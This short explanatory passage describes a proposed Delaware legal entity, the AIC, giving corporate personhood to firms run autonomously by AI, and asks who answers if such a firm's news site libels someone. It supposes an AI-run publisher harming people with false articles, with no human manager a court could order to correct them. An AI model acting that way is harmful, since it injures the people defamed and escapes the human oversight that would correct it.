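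Some publishers may eventually have no people in charge. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a new kind of legal entity, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that AI runs autonomously. If an AIC ran a news site, anyone it libelled could sue the company. But the company might be unable to pay unless the law also required it to hold enough money or insurance, and there might be no manager whom a court could order to correct the article.
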